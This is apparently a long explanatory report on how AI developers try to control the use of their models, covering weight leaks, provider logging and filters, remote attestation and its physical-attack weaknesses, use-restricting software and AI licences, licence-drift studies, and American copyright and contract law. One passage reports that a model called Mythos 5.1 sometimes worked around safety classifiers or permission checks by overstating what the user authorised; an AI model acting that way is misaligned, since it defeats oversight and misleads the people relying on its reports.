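Weights can also leak. Meta announced a language model called LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but by then anyone who wanted the model could find it. The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. Its chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of one of Mistral's older models.

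In both cases, the developer had already sent the files to people outside the company, so neither leak was strictly a failure of hosted access. Meta's application form restricted how applicants could use the model, but those it approved could download the weights. A provider that never sends out its weights has fewer people to trust, but it still has to protect them from theft through its employees, contractors and data centres. After a single theft, the thief would control every later safeguard on the stolen copy.

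A developer who wanted Fable 5.1's abilities without its filters could get them without theft by waiting for an equally good open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the leading closed ones. If that gap held, an open-weight equivalent of Fable 5.1 would arrive around the beginning of January 2027.

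The estimate concerns general ability, and the gap may be wider in particular subjects, especially if developers filter their training data. A delay of a few months can also be useful. In April 2026, two months before it released Fable 5 to the public, Anthropic gave an earlier model of this class to a limited group of organisations that defend computer systems or maintain critical software. This gave the organisations time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had the same help. A delay is probably less useful in biology, where developing a new vaccine or treatment can take years.

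### Changes the provider makes

This arrangement doesn't bind the provider, which can change the filters, account tiers and logging rules. Anthropic changed its logging rules twice in three months. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it required all traffic to be kept for 30 days so that it could look for attacks spread across many requests. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) notes that Anthropic did this even though it had agreed with several business customers not to keep their data at all.

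In September it announced a different system, in which business customers store the logs in cloud accounts they control. Automated checks for misuse continue, but by default the customer carries out any human review. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no retention. The new system gives a bank with confidential records more privacy and a good way to catch a dishonest employee. But if the customer is the one misusing the model, it would be reviewing its own conduct.

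Providers can also use the logs to find misconduct by the model. Anthropic monitored use inside the company and found that Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored exchanges. A provider that reviews less of its customers' traffic is less likely to find such cases there.

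A government can also make the provider withdraw a model. On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a US export-control directive, which it said covered all access to both models. Customers could use Fable 5 again by September. No government could have withdrawn a downloaded model from every user in this way. This power can stop a dangerous model, but it can also interrupt a hospital's work, and customers have no technical means of resisting either.

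Anthropic also withdrew a promise about how it would develop its models. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's plan for handling catastrophic risks, was published in September 2023. It committed Anthropic to pausing the development of more powerful models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

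Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one careful developer paused while others continued, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do research on the most advanced models. The company also said that tests often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had moved slowly.

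Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had seen an early draft. He told TIME that he understood the reasoning but worried that once the fixed thresholds were gone, danger could increase gradually without any one moment setting off an alarm. Other critics saw the change as proof that voluntary promises give way under commercial pressure.

A promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company that made it, yet Anthropic gave competition as its reason for withdrawing its pledge to pause. It may well be right that a pause by one company would achieve little. People who had relied on the pledge could criticise Anthropic but could not force it to keep its promise. A customer that finds out a provider has weakened a filter can at least cancel its subscription.

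### Remote attestation

A hospital might want to run a model on its own machines so that patients' records never leave the building. The provider would ordinarily have to hand over the weights, and with them control of the filters. Remote attestation, which lets one machine verify what software another is running, could let the provider keep some of that control. OpenAI avoids the problem in its military work by offering its models only through the cloud, where it says it retains "full discretion over our safety stack".

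With attestation, the provider would first encrypt the weights and send them to the hospital together with an approved program that contains the filters. The encrypted file is useless without a key, which stays with the provider or another key holder. The machine then has to earn the key:

1. As the program loads, a protected part of the hardware computes its fingerprint, m = H(program). Changing any part of the program changes m.
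2. The key holder sends the machine a fresh random number r, so that nobody can pass off an old proof as a new one.
3. The hardware signs m and r with a secret built into the chip and returns the signature.
4. The key holder uses the chip maker's certificate to confirm that the signature came from genuine hardware. It also compares m with a list of approved fingerprints.
5. If everything matches, the key holder sends the decryption key into a protected area of memory that the machine's owner cannot read. The program decrypts the weights there and starts work.

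If one of the hospital's developers deletes the output filter, the fingerprint no longer matches and the key holder withholds the key, so the developer can't run the model with the altered program. Stable Diffusion's weights, by contrast, worked equally well without the safety checker.

The fingerprint identifies the program but does not show that it is free of flaws. An approved version with a flaw that lets the owner copy the weights will pass every check. The approved program also has to include everything that could affect the filters, so Anderson's requirement that the checking mechanism be small enough to test completely applies again.

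Several parties have to be trustworthy. The chip maker must protect the signing secrets and build hardware that reports accurately. The key holder must withhold the key from unapproved programs, and whoever maintains the list must not approve a version without filters. A provider that holds the key and controls the list is as free to change its rules as it was on its own servers. Giving the key to an independent body would limit that freedom, though the provider could still keep an unencrypted copy of the weights.

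Much of the equipment is already on the market. Intel and AMD sell processors with these functions, Nvidia introduced them in its H100 AI chips, and the large cloud companies rent machines that use them. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, has an iPhone check a server's software before sending it personal data. Google has offered its Gemini models on customers' own premises since 2025, with hardware protection for both the model and the customer's data. Companies have mostly used the technology to keep information secret. The same components are needed to keep a safety filter in place, but they must then guard against the machine's owner.

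Physical possession of the hardware then becomes a serious problem. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing secrets from current Intel and AMD processors, and that could also undermine attestation for Nvidia's chips. Intel and AMD replied that they do not promise protection against physical attacks of this kind. That exclusion is reasonable for a cloud company that guards its data centers, but a hospital that runs the model on its own premises can open the machine at any time.

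## Software licences that forbid harmful use

Developers who hand over a working copy of a program usually cannot control it through a server or hardware check, but they can attach a licence. A program's author normally owns its copyright, so other people need permission to copy or change it, and the author can make that permission conditional. Most conditions protect the author, for example by requiring users to keep the copyright notice. A few authors have also tried to protect other people by forbidding harmful uses. This works only if the people who receive the software read the condition, obey it and pass it on.

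### "Good, not Evil"

In 2002 the American programmer Douglas Crockford published software for JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. He used the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with a program, but added one sentence: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil" (*JSON License*, in the SPDX catalogue of software licences).

Meeker (2019), a corporate lawyer, wrote in *Good and not Evil* that clients had been asking her for years what to do about the clause. Crockford liked to tell audiences that IBM had worried about what its customers might do with another of his programs, which had the same clause, and that he had given IBM permission to use it for evil.

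The volunteers who assemble Linux distributions, large collections of free programs, objected to the licence. Participants on Debian's mailing list had discussed it repeatedly over the years and always judged it non-free, according to a message on the list (2012). The message was a reply to a volunteer who took the clause for a joke and proposed defining the use of Debian as not evil. Izdebski (2019) told a colleague at Fedora, another distribution, that Fedora did not allow the licence. Debian's automatic package checker has an error message specifically for this clause, *license-problem-json-evil*.

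The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after several hundred open-source projects, first accepted the clause because it was "clearly a joke". According to Black Duck, a company that sells licence-checking software, the foundation changed its mind in 2016 because company lawyers might not get the joke and so avoid Apache's software.

One complaint about the JSON licence was that nobody could tell what the clause prohibited. In a reader comment on the LWN news article *Apache and the JSON license*, elw (2016) pointed out that employees of the US National Security Agency would describe their surveillance of Americans as good. The other complaint was that the licence restricted use at all, which clearer wording would not have changed.

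Developers who disliked the clause could easily avoid it. The project-management program Trac replaced its JSON software in less than two months. Bourg (2014), while working on a Debian package, found that Crockford himself had released a version without the clause in 2006, under Apache's standard licence, so that one project could use it. The clause created a lot of work for careful people, and these discussions contain no evidence that it ever hindered anyone with bad intentions.

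### Asimov's law and the Hippocratic License

The GPU project (unrelated to graphics chips) let volunteers pool their computers' spare time. In 2006 its developers added a ban on military use to the GNU General Public License (GPL). They adapted Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics into a rule that nobody may modify or run the program to harm a human being, or through inaction permit such harm.

Asimov's law makes a poor licence term. It is unclear what "through inaction" requires of somebody who runs a program, who might break the licence by failing to lend their computer to flood forecasters. The wording also doesn't match the stated aim, since it would allow an army hospital to use the program but might bar a civilian maker of rat poison if a child swallowed some. The developers could add the rule only to code they had written themselves, because the GPL forbids adding restrictions to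 other people's code when passing it on.

The Hippocratic License came out of a protest over the software company Chef's contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. After programmers learned of the contract in September 2019, Seth Vargo, a former Chef employee, took down free code that Chef's product relied on. Chef soon put a copy back, as the code's licence allowed. Coraline Ada Ehmke, a programmer and activist, then published the Hippocratic License, which would have given an author in Vargo's position grounds to object. It added to the MIT licence a ban on knowingly harming people in violation of the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

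The Declaration is a better standard than Crockford's "Evil", because people can read it and lawyers have argued about its meaning for decades. Later versions of the licence added optional modules on subjects such as mass surveillance. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open source, replied that software under the licence was not open source. Chef announced within days of the protest that it would not renew the contract, so public pressure achieved the result Ehmke wanted without the need for a licence.

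### The freedom to run a program for any purpose

The Free Software Foundation defines free software by four freedoms: to run the program for any purpose (freedom 0), to study and change it, to share copies, and to share modified versions. Ortolo (2012), a Debian developer, noted that the foundation regards the JSON licence as non-free because it conflicts with freedom 0. The Open Source Initiative has a similar rule against licences that forbid use in a particular field, and gives genetic research as an example.

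In a 2012 essay, Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, argued against licences that restrict how people use software. He compared such restrictions to selling pens with conditions on what people may write, and argued that toolmakers should not have that sort of power over users. He also doubted that the restrictions would work and worried about what would happen if many authors imposed them.

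Any software author can write use restrictions, including authors whose morals the inventors of the Hippocratic License would detest. Suppose a hospital installs a Linux distribution with 1,000 programs, and each program's author forbids ten uses. The hospital's lawyers would have to check 10,000 clauses. If one author forbade use by anyone who performs abortions and another forbade use by anyone who refuses to perform them, no hospital could comply with both.

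Supporters of restrictions answer that freedom 0 protects the user, but the person who needs protection is often someone else, such as a migrant being tracked by an agency that uses the software. They add that an author who gives work away has no duty to give it to that agency. This seems ethically right, but it does not answer Stallman's practical objections. Those objections are somewhat weaker for AI, since a product may rely on hundreds of ordinary programs but only one or two models.

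### How Responsible AI Licenses work

Responsible AI Licenses, or RAILs, date from 2018. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary*, several of whom help run the initiative behind them, describe them as a middle course for researchers who would otherwise have to publish a model without restrictions or keep it to themselves. The "OpenRAIL" variety has three parts:

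- a permission to use, change and share the model, including commercially;
- a list of forbidden uses;
- a duty to put the same list into the terms of every copy and every modified version.

The third part works like the GPL, except that people have to pass on restrictions instead of the freedom to modify. The research collaboration BigScience released its language model BLOOM under such a licence in 2022. A company that fine-tunes BLOOM to write letters for insurers has to include BigScience's restrictions in its contracts with them. An insurer that adapts the model further and gives it to a subsidiary has to do the same.

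The list survives only if each developer who modifies the system passes it on. If nine in ten developers did so, its chance of surviving five successive modifications would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If one in ten did, the chance would be 1 in 100,000.

Stable Diffusion's first licence had nearly the same terms as BLOOM's. Both forbid, among other things, harassment, medical advice and fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights. Meta's Llama licence, which the company introduced with Llama 2 in July 2023, also lets people modify and sell the model, and it refers them to a separate acceptable-use policy for the forbidden uses. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) calls it "commercially permissive", but it protects Meta's business as well as the public:

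| | BLOOM and the first Stable Diffusion | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Military use | No specific ban | Forbidden |
| Very large companies | Same terms as everyone else | Need a separate licence from Meta above 700 million monthly users |
| Using the output to train another model | Allowed, but a model trained to imitate the original inherits the restrictions | Forbidden if it improves a rival language model |

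A licence that lists forbidden uses may not forbid users from removing the model's other safeguards. Switching off Stable Diffusion's safety checker, for example, did not by itself breach the model's licence. In September 2024, Meta's policy for Llama 3.2 did forbid users from intentionally removing safety measures. Stable Diffusion's licence reserved a right to restrict misuse remotely and asked users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, but the developers had no technical means of enforcing either term on a downloaded copy.

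### Adoption

RAILs spread quickly at first. McDuff and colleagues counted them among the models on Hugging Face that had any licence at all:

| Date | Models under a RAIL | Share of licensed models |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24% |

Another 3,566 models used the Llama 2 licence in January 2024. Much of the growth came from Stable Diffusion and its many modified versions. Anyone who modifies such a model has to keep its terms, so fewer than 41,700 developers deliberately chose restrictions. RAILs ranked fourth by number of downloads, behind the Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licences.

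By May 2025 the share had halved to 12.1% of almost 650,000 licensed models, which would be about 79,000, according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025). The number of restricted models had therefore nearly doubled while the number of licensed models almost quadrupled. An April 2025 count by researchers at Queen's University in Canada is higher, at 114,797 models or 19%, probably because it groups licences such as Llama's with the RAILs.

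The original developer can change the licence between releases. Stable Diffusion moved from a RAIL to an ordinary open-source licence and back again. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 under a licence that forbids certain uses, and its R1 model a month later under the MIT licence, which forbids none. McDuff and colleagues think these changes reflect uncertainty about terms that nobody has standardised or tested in court. They may also reflect competition, since a developer choosing between two equally good models to build on will tend to prefer the one that doesn't require legal advice.

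Several leading developers have, like DeepSeek, released models under licences that don't forbid uses such as making weapons or harassing people. OpenAI published gpt-oss under the Apache licence in August 2025. In early 2026 Z.AI released GLM-5 under the MIT licence, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 under a modified MIT licence that adds only a requirement that very large commercial products display the model's name. The law still forbids making weapons or harassing people, but somebody who uses GLM-5 for a purpose that Llama's policy forbids breaks no agreement with Z.AI.

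### What happens to the terms downstream

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), who also made the April 2025 count, tested whether software that uses a model keeps the restrictions in the model's licence. They searched GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, for programs that mention any of 9,112 popular models from Hugging Face. They then analysed the code to confirm that each program ran the model and did not just name it in a comment, which left 136,375 projects. Finally, they compared the licences in each project's files with the model's licence.

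Researchers checked 362,424 links between a model and a project against rules they had compiled for combining licences, and 35.5% broke them. In 85% of these conflicts, a project used a model with an AI-specific licence but declared only a permissive one such as MIT. Only 0.4% of the projects built on such models kept an AI-specific licence. The researchers call this loss of terms "license drift".

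The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how one reads the licences. When the researchers applied rules based on the European Commission's licensing guide, which was written for ordinary software, the conflict rate fell to 3.2%. Their own rules assume that an application must include the model's terms even if its code is under another licence. But many of these applications contain no copy of the model. They download it to the user's computer from Hugging Face, which displays the licence, so it is debatable whether the programmer has distributed anything the licence covers. The rate of legal breaches may therefore be much lower than 35.5%. But a person who installs the application will probably never see the list of forbidden uses, whoever is legally at fault.

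In a follow-up study, *Don't Trust the Label*, much the same team (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) found similar losses when they traced chains from datasets through models to applications. AI-specific licences were kept in 4.2% of the steps from model to application. For example, StarCoder, a model that writes program code, has a licence that lists forbidden uses. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder and declared some licence, 314 had dropped StarCoder's.

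Most programmers neglect licences of every kind, so the 314 developers were not necessarily trying to escape the restrictions. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined models under permissive licences, which require little more than a copyright notice. Only 5.75% of applications kept the notice, although copying it takes a minute. Copyleft licences such as the GPL do better, surviving 39% of the steps from model to application in *Don't Trust the Label*. Companies have had software that detects copyleft licences for decades, but no equivalent exists for a ban on surveillance.

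Modified models are a clearer case than applications, because a fine-tuned model contains the original's weights and so the duty to pass on the terms applies. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compared 320,065 pairs of parent and derived models on Hugging Face. The licences differed in about 15% of pairs, and most changes were from restrictive terms to looser ones. Google's licence for its Gemma models required developers to give every recipient a copy of the terms, yet when the licence on a Gemma derivative changed, it most often became Apache or MIT. The 15% covers all licences, including permissive ones that developers have little reason to change, so it does not measure how often people drop restrictions.

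All these studies count labels, which are only indirect evidence of conduct. Whether a project keeps StarCoder's licence file doesn't show whether anyone uses the model in a way the licence forbids. *Machine Learning in the Wild* (2026) examines conduct more directly, by comparing what 45 open-source projects do with the terms of the models they use. All 45 are in fields that EU law classes as high-risk. The researchers judged that 25 potentially broke the terms, for example by using a model in healthcare or finance where its provider ruled that out. All 25 used proprietary models, mainly because few open-weight models had terms that a project could break. The sample is small, and the rate is probably lower outside these high-risk fields.

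### A Chinese military chatbot built on Llama

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on an early Llama model with 13 billion weights. The researchers had described ChatBIT in a paper that June. They had fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 military dialogues to help gather intelligence and make operational decisions. It was unclear whether the army had put it into service.

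Meta replied that any use of its models by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorised and broke its acceptable-use policy. It added that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Both statements may be true, but in the second Meta comes close to conceding that the ban had no practical effect. Meta could terminate the researchers' licence, which would oblige them to delete the model, but it could not make a foreign army comply or even find out whether it had.

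The breach came to light only because the researchers published a paper about it. The chance of a sanction, q in the condition g > c + qF, was close to zero for a team that kept its work secret, and nobody sanctioned this team even after it published. A military laboratory that keeps its work secret would not appear in any record, so one known case is little evidence of how common such use is.

Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US government agencies and their contractors for national security work, including the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. It later extended the offer to several allied countries. Meta's policy had banned military use since Llama 2, but the company waived the ban for the armed forces it wanted to help, much as Crockford had waived his clause for IBM. A licensor can waive its own use restriction whenever it wants,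 so an engineer who had chosen Llama because of the ban had no say in the exception.

### What the terms achieve without a lawsuit

Courts have not yet decided how enforceable such terms are, but McDuff and colleagues argue that the terms deter misuse even when nobody sues, because companies employ lawyers to make sure they comply with their agreements. The story of IBM and the reaction at Apache suggest that they are right about large organisations. But the people this deters are the least likely to build a harassment bot. Restrictions probably make the most difference to respectable companies with questionable plans. For example, a bank that wants to use BLOOM to reject loan applications automatically may keep a loan officer involved after its lawyers warn that the licence forbids fully automated decisions affecting people's legal rights.

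Developers also sometimes fix licence problems when someone without a legal claim reports them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, reported 60 licence conflicts to the developers of projects that use language models. The developers confirmed 11 and had fixed eight by the time the study appeared. Six of the confirmed cases involved AI-specific licences such as Llama 2's. Eight out of 60 is a small share, but it took only messages from strangers. However, correcting a licence file is much easier than giving up a profitable use.

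A licence breach also gives a platform such as Hugging Face a reason to take a model down, but platforms can act without one. In June 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from one of the most offensive boards on 4chan. GPT-4chan was built on GPT-J, whose Apache licence has no list of forbidden uses, so Hugging Face relied on its own judgement of the harm. A licence term might make such a decision easier to defend, particularly if the original developer asks for it. But it doesn't make the platform look for breaches, and 10a Labs counted thousands of models on Hugging Face that had their safeguards removed and that anyone could download.

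Licences may also help to establish norms about what developers should not do. McDuff and colleagues compared 77 clauses from seven licences and grouped them into 22 restrictions. Nearly all the licences forbade discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. PEReN, a French government body that advises regulators, has said that it prefers very open models whose licence rules out unethical uses. But it is easy to agree on such broad terms. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites an argument that restrictions on conduct are justified only if they are clear, predictable and proportionate, and if society broadly agrees that the conduct is wrong. A ban on "misleading" content does not easily meet the requirement of clarity, and neither did Crockford's ban on evil.

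In 2025 McDuff and colleagues examined how to tell whether people comply with these licences. Over 14 months, people had used a website the team ran to generate 308 custom Responsible AI Licences (RAILs). Writing and counting licences had become easy, they argued, but tools for tracking adherence were "severely lacking". Existing scanners can find a restricted model in somebody's code but are much worse at showing what the person does with it. Large companies might be able to investigate, but a university group that publishes a model usually can't. Without better tools, McDuff and colleagues expect more violations and growing cynicism about the licences.

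They suggest a public channel for reporting violations and two technical aids, fingerprints and watermarks. A fingerprint is a hidden trait that identifies a model even after someone has fine-tuned it, and a watermark marks the model's output. Either could help trace a large number of fake news articles to a particular model. The investigator would then know which licence applied, but would still have to find the person who ran the model. Neither would have exposed ChatBIT if its makers had kept both the program and its answers inside a military network.

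McDuff and colleagues also mention the possibility that developers who cannot trace misuse will instead try to make their models perform badly at the forbidden tasks, for example by circuit breaking.

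## Whether courts would enforce a use restriction

A developer who traces a forbidden use to a particular person still has to persuade a court that the licence binds that person. Suppose a Californian company, A, releases an image model on its website. Anyone who wants to download it has to click a button accepting a licence with three terms:

1. Users may not make sexual images of real people without their consent.
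2. Nobody may publish a version of the model with its safeguards removed.
3. Anyone who republishes the model, changed or unchanged, must pass on these terms.

B, a hobbyist, clicks the button, downloads the model and removes its safeguards. B then publishes the result on another site under the MIT licence, which has no such terms. C finds B's version there, never visits A's site, and uses the model to make fake nude pictures of a colleague.

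The colleague may be able to sue C under privacy law or a law on intimate images, whatever A's licence says. A might also sue, for copyright infringement or breach of contract. It can bring a copyright claim against anyone who copies its protected work without permission, but a contract claim only against someone who made an agreement with it. B made one, but C did not, so A's chances against C depend largely on whether A owns a copyright in the weights.

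### Copyright in model weights

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Henderson and Lemley doubt that a use restriction on an AI system would be enforceable under American law. Henderson teaches computer science and public policy at Princeton, and Lemley law at Stanford.

American copyright protects the work of human authors. The US Copyright Office said in 2023 that someone who asks a chatbot for a poem about copyright law in Shakespeare's style has not written the poem, because the machine determined the rhymes and the words. Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to training. Developers choose the data and the method, but an automated process sets each of the billions of weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably just a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

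A could answer that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros a computer runs, although people can hardly read it. Apple won that point on appeal in 1983. Henderson and Lemley reply that software translates a program somebody wrote by hand into object code, whereas weights have no such human original.

A's other arguments also have problems. It could claim copyright in its selection of training data, but automatically collecting whatever is on the web takes little creativity, and a model rarely resembles its dataset closely enough to count as a version of it. It could argue that the weights contain copies of pictures A made, but that would help the artists and publishers who are suing AI companies on the theory that models contain copies of their work. A probably owns the software it supplies for running the model, but B can use somebody else's.

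A defender of A's claim might argue that developers make creative choices, as photographers do. In 1884 the US Supreme Court upheld copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had chosen the pose, clothes and lighting, even though a camera made the image. The comparison seems most convincing for a model fine-tuned on a few hundred examples written by a person, and least convincing for one pretrained on much of the web.

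No American court appears to have decided the question by late 2026. In March 2025 a federal appeals court confirmed that a work needs a human author, but the applicant had said that a machine alone made the picture he wanted to register, so the ruling doesn't settle how much human choice is enough. Commentators mostly side with Henderson and Lemley. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026), a guide for lawyers, calls copyright in trained weights unlikely for lack of human authorship, and a patent on bare numbers unlikely as well. The Leaflet's *The heart of AI is not the code it is the weights* reports only that influential commentary suggests weights may not be copyrightable.

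Meta came closest to testing the point when it sent copyright takedown notices over copies of the leaked LLaMA weights. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta eventually gave up, partly because people had begun to contest the notices.

### Conditions and promises

Even if A owns a copyright, breaking A's licence is not always infringement. A licence can contain conditions, which limit the permission to copy, and promises, which lawyers call covenants. Someone who copies in breach of a condition infringes the copyright, but someone who breaks only a promise still has permission to copy, so the owner can sue only for breach of contract.

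*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) established that free software licences can contain conditions enforceable under copyright law. Robert Jacobsen led a volunteer project that wrote software for controlling model trains. Its licence let anyone copy and change the files provided that they kept the credits and described their changes. Matthew Katzer's company put some of the files into a commercial product without the authors' names or copyright notices. The trial court treated the licence terms as promises and refused to order the company to stop. The appeals court disagreed, partly because the licence called its terms "conditions" and used the words "provided that". It also recognised that people who give software away can have an economic interest in receiving credit and tracing later versions.

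Jacobsen won that argument, but the trial court again refused him an immediate order when the case went back to it, because he had not shown that he was likely to suffer irreparable harm. Katzer settled in 2010 and agreed to pay $100,000.

*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) set a limit that matters more for AI. MDY sold Glider, a program that played the early levels of the online game World of Warcraft for its users. Blizzard, the game's owner, banned such programs in its terms and argued that players who used Glider lost their permission to run the game, so they infringed its copyright each time their computers copied the game into memory.

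The appeals court for California and other western states rejected this. It held that breaking a licence term is infringement only if the breach goes beyond the permission and the owner's complaint concerns one of the exclusive rights of copyright, such as copying, adapting or distributing the work. Glider's users had cheated, but Glider did not copy or alter the game's code. Otherwise, the court reasoned, a software company could turn any behaviour it disliked into copyright infringement by making good behaviour a condition of the licence. (Blizzard won part of the case under a separate law on technical locks.)

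If A's weights are protected and a court follows both decisions, its three terms would probably fare as follows:

| Term | Who breaks it | Connection with copyright | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sexual images without consent | C | None: the objection is to what C does with the model | Breach of contract, if C had agreed to the term |
| No publishing without safeguards | B | B adapts and distributes the model | Infringement, if the licence words it as a condition |
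| Pass on the terms | B | B distributes copies | Infringement, as in *Jacobsen* |

Copyright law gives the least support to the ban on harmful use, which is the only term that describes the harm A wants to prevent. Careful drafting may not change this, since the *MDY* court was worried about that kind of drafting.

A could still sue C for infringement on another ground, because B had no right to offer A's model under the MIT licence and C's download was therefore an unauthorised copy. A would not have to prove that C agreed to anything or made the pictures. A would have the same claim against someone who used B's copy for something harmless, such as drawing birthday cards. Some licences, including the GPL, give everyone down the chain permission directly from the original developer. If A's licence did this, C could rely on that permission only by accepting its terms.

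Copyright would also let a court order B to stop distributing the model and hand over any profits. If A had registered its copyright in time, it could instead of those profits claim statutory damages of up to $150,000 for deliberate infringement of one work. The developer in the earlier example stood to gain $50,000 by removing safeguards, so even that maximum would be a deterrent only if the chance of having to pay it were above about one in three.

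### What a contract can reach

If the weights are not protected, nobody needs A's permission to copy them, and A has to rely on its agreement with B. B's click probably created that agreement, because American courts generally enforce prominently displayed online terms. Henderson and Lemley note that the official download pages for Meta's Llama and Stability AI's models require people to accept the terms.

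C never agreed to the terms. People can get even an unaltered model without agreeing to any, as Henderson and Lemley found with a Stable Diffusion model available through a page that showed no terms. Courts have sometimes let a restriction travel with an object or a copy of a program and bind later owners, but they are reluctant to do so. B could in principle sue C if B had passed on the terms, but in this example B didn't, and someone who strips out safeguards is unlikely to sue to defend them.

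Even if a court found that B broke the contract, it might award A only one dollar. Contract damages are meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept the agreement. A gave the model away, so it lost no sale when B published an altered copy. A could try to prove that the scandal damaged its reputation, but most of the harm fell on C's colleague.

A could instead ask the court to order B to take the model down, which would help if A acted before many people had downloaded it. Or A could write into the licence that B owes a fixed sum, say $10,000, for each breach. American courts enforce such clauses when the sum is a reasonable estimate of the likely loss and refuse when it is a punishment, so a company that loses nothing will struggle to justify a large figure.

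### When copyright law displaces the contract

B could also argue that federal copyright law overrides the contract claim. Copyright law overrides state-law claims, including contract claims, that amount to copyright under another name. It can do so even when the material has no copyright protection, because Congress left some things unprotected so that everyone could use them.

American courts disagree about how far this goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company sold a database of telephone listings on disc under a licence that forbade commercial use, and a buyer put the listings online for his own business. The court enforced the licence even though it assumed that copyright did not protect the listings, reasoning that a contract affects only the people who make it. This precedent is encouraging for A because the court upheld a use restriction on material that A's opponents would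 compare to weights. But the court added that the licence would not bind someone who found the disc in the street, and C is in much the same position as that person.

Other courts are less willing to enforce such terms. Genius, a website where fans write out song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of service. Genius did not own the lyrics, and in 2022 an appeals court in New York held that copyright law displaced its contract claim. In 2024 a federal judge in California, William Alsup, dismissed claims the social network X brought against Bright Data, a company that collects and sells public posts. He held that X was trying to use standard terms, imposed on hundreds of millions of people, to create a private copyright system for posts it did not own. He thought copyright law would not displace privacy laws, because their purpose lies outside copyright.

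Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to do worst under this test and narrow bans on harmful use to do best. Their example is a group that copies ChatGPT's answers onto social media as part of a disinformation campaign. OpenAI could argue that it objects to the purpose of the copying, which copyright doesn't cover. Judge Alsup's reasoning could still defeat the claim if other courts adopt it.

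This reverses the order in the table. The terms about copying and republishing are A's strongest if A has a copyright, but its most vulnerable if A has to rely on contract. The ban on sexual images is more likely to survive as a contract term, but C made the images without ever agreeing to the ban, and B, who did agree, made none.

### Outsiders who enforce a licence

The colleague's loss is real, unlike A's, so she might be better placed to enforce the licence. Contract law sometimes lets a third-party beneficiary, someone outside a contract whom the parties intended to benefit, enforce it. In California, such a person can sue if, among other things, helping people like them was a motivating purpose of the contract.

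A lawsuit over televisions is testing this idea for software licences. Software Freedom Conservancy, an American non-profit that defends free software, bought a Vizio television in 2018 and found that it ran Linux and other programs under the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes such programs to make their source code available. The Conservancy asked Vizio for the code and considered its answers inadequate. It sued in 2021 as a buyer, because it had not written the programs.

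A federal court held that copyright law did not displace Software Freedom Conservancy's claim against Vizio, and the case returned to a Californian state court, where Vizio made the same argument. According to the Conservancy, the judge refused on 29 December 2023 to decide the case for Vizio without a trial. FOSS Force's *Docket Traffic Jam Delays Software Freedom Conservancy Vs Vizio Trial* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2025 Judge Sandy Leal issued a tentative ruling that Vizio owed the Conservancy the code.

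On 17 February 2026 the judge sent both of the Conservancy's arguments to trial instead of deciding the case that way, according to Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source*, a law firm's note to clients. The first argument is that every buyer can enforce the GPL. She called this unsettled because the evidence about the licence's purpose conflicted. The second is that Vizio made a direct offer of the code in a menu on the television and a Conservancy employee accepted it. The parties dispute who asked for the code and when. The trial was due in August 2026, but in September the Conservancy's page still listed it for "late 2026".

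The judge had already read the licence narrowly on another point, ruling on 23 December 2025 that this version of the GPL does not require Vizio to let owners reinstall modified software or to keep the television working if they do. A later version does require makers of consumer devices to supply installation information. The Conservancy called the ruling irrelevant to its claim. The ruling suggests that a court would enforce the duties written in an AI licence but would not add others just because they serve the licence's general aim.

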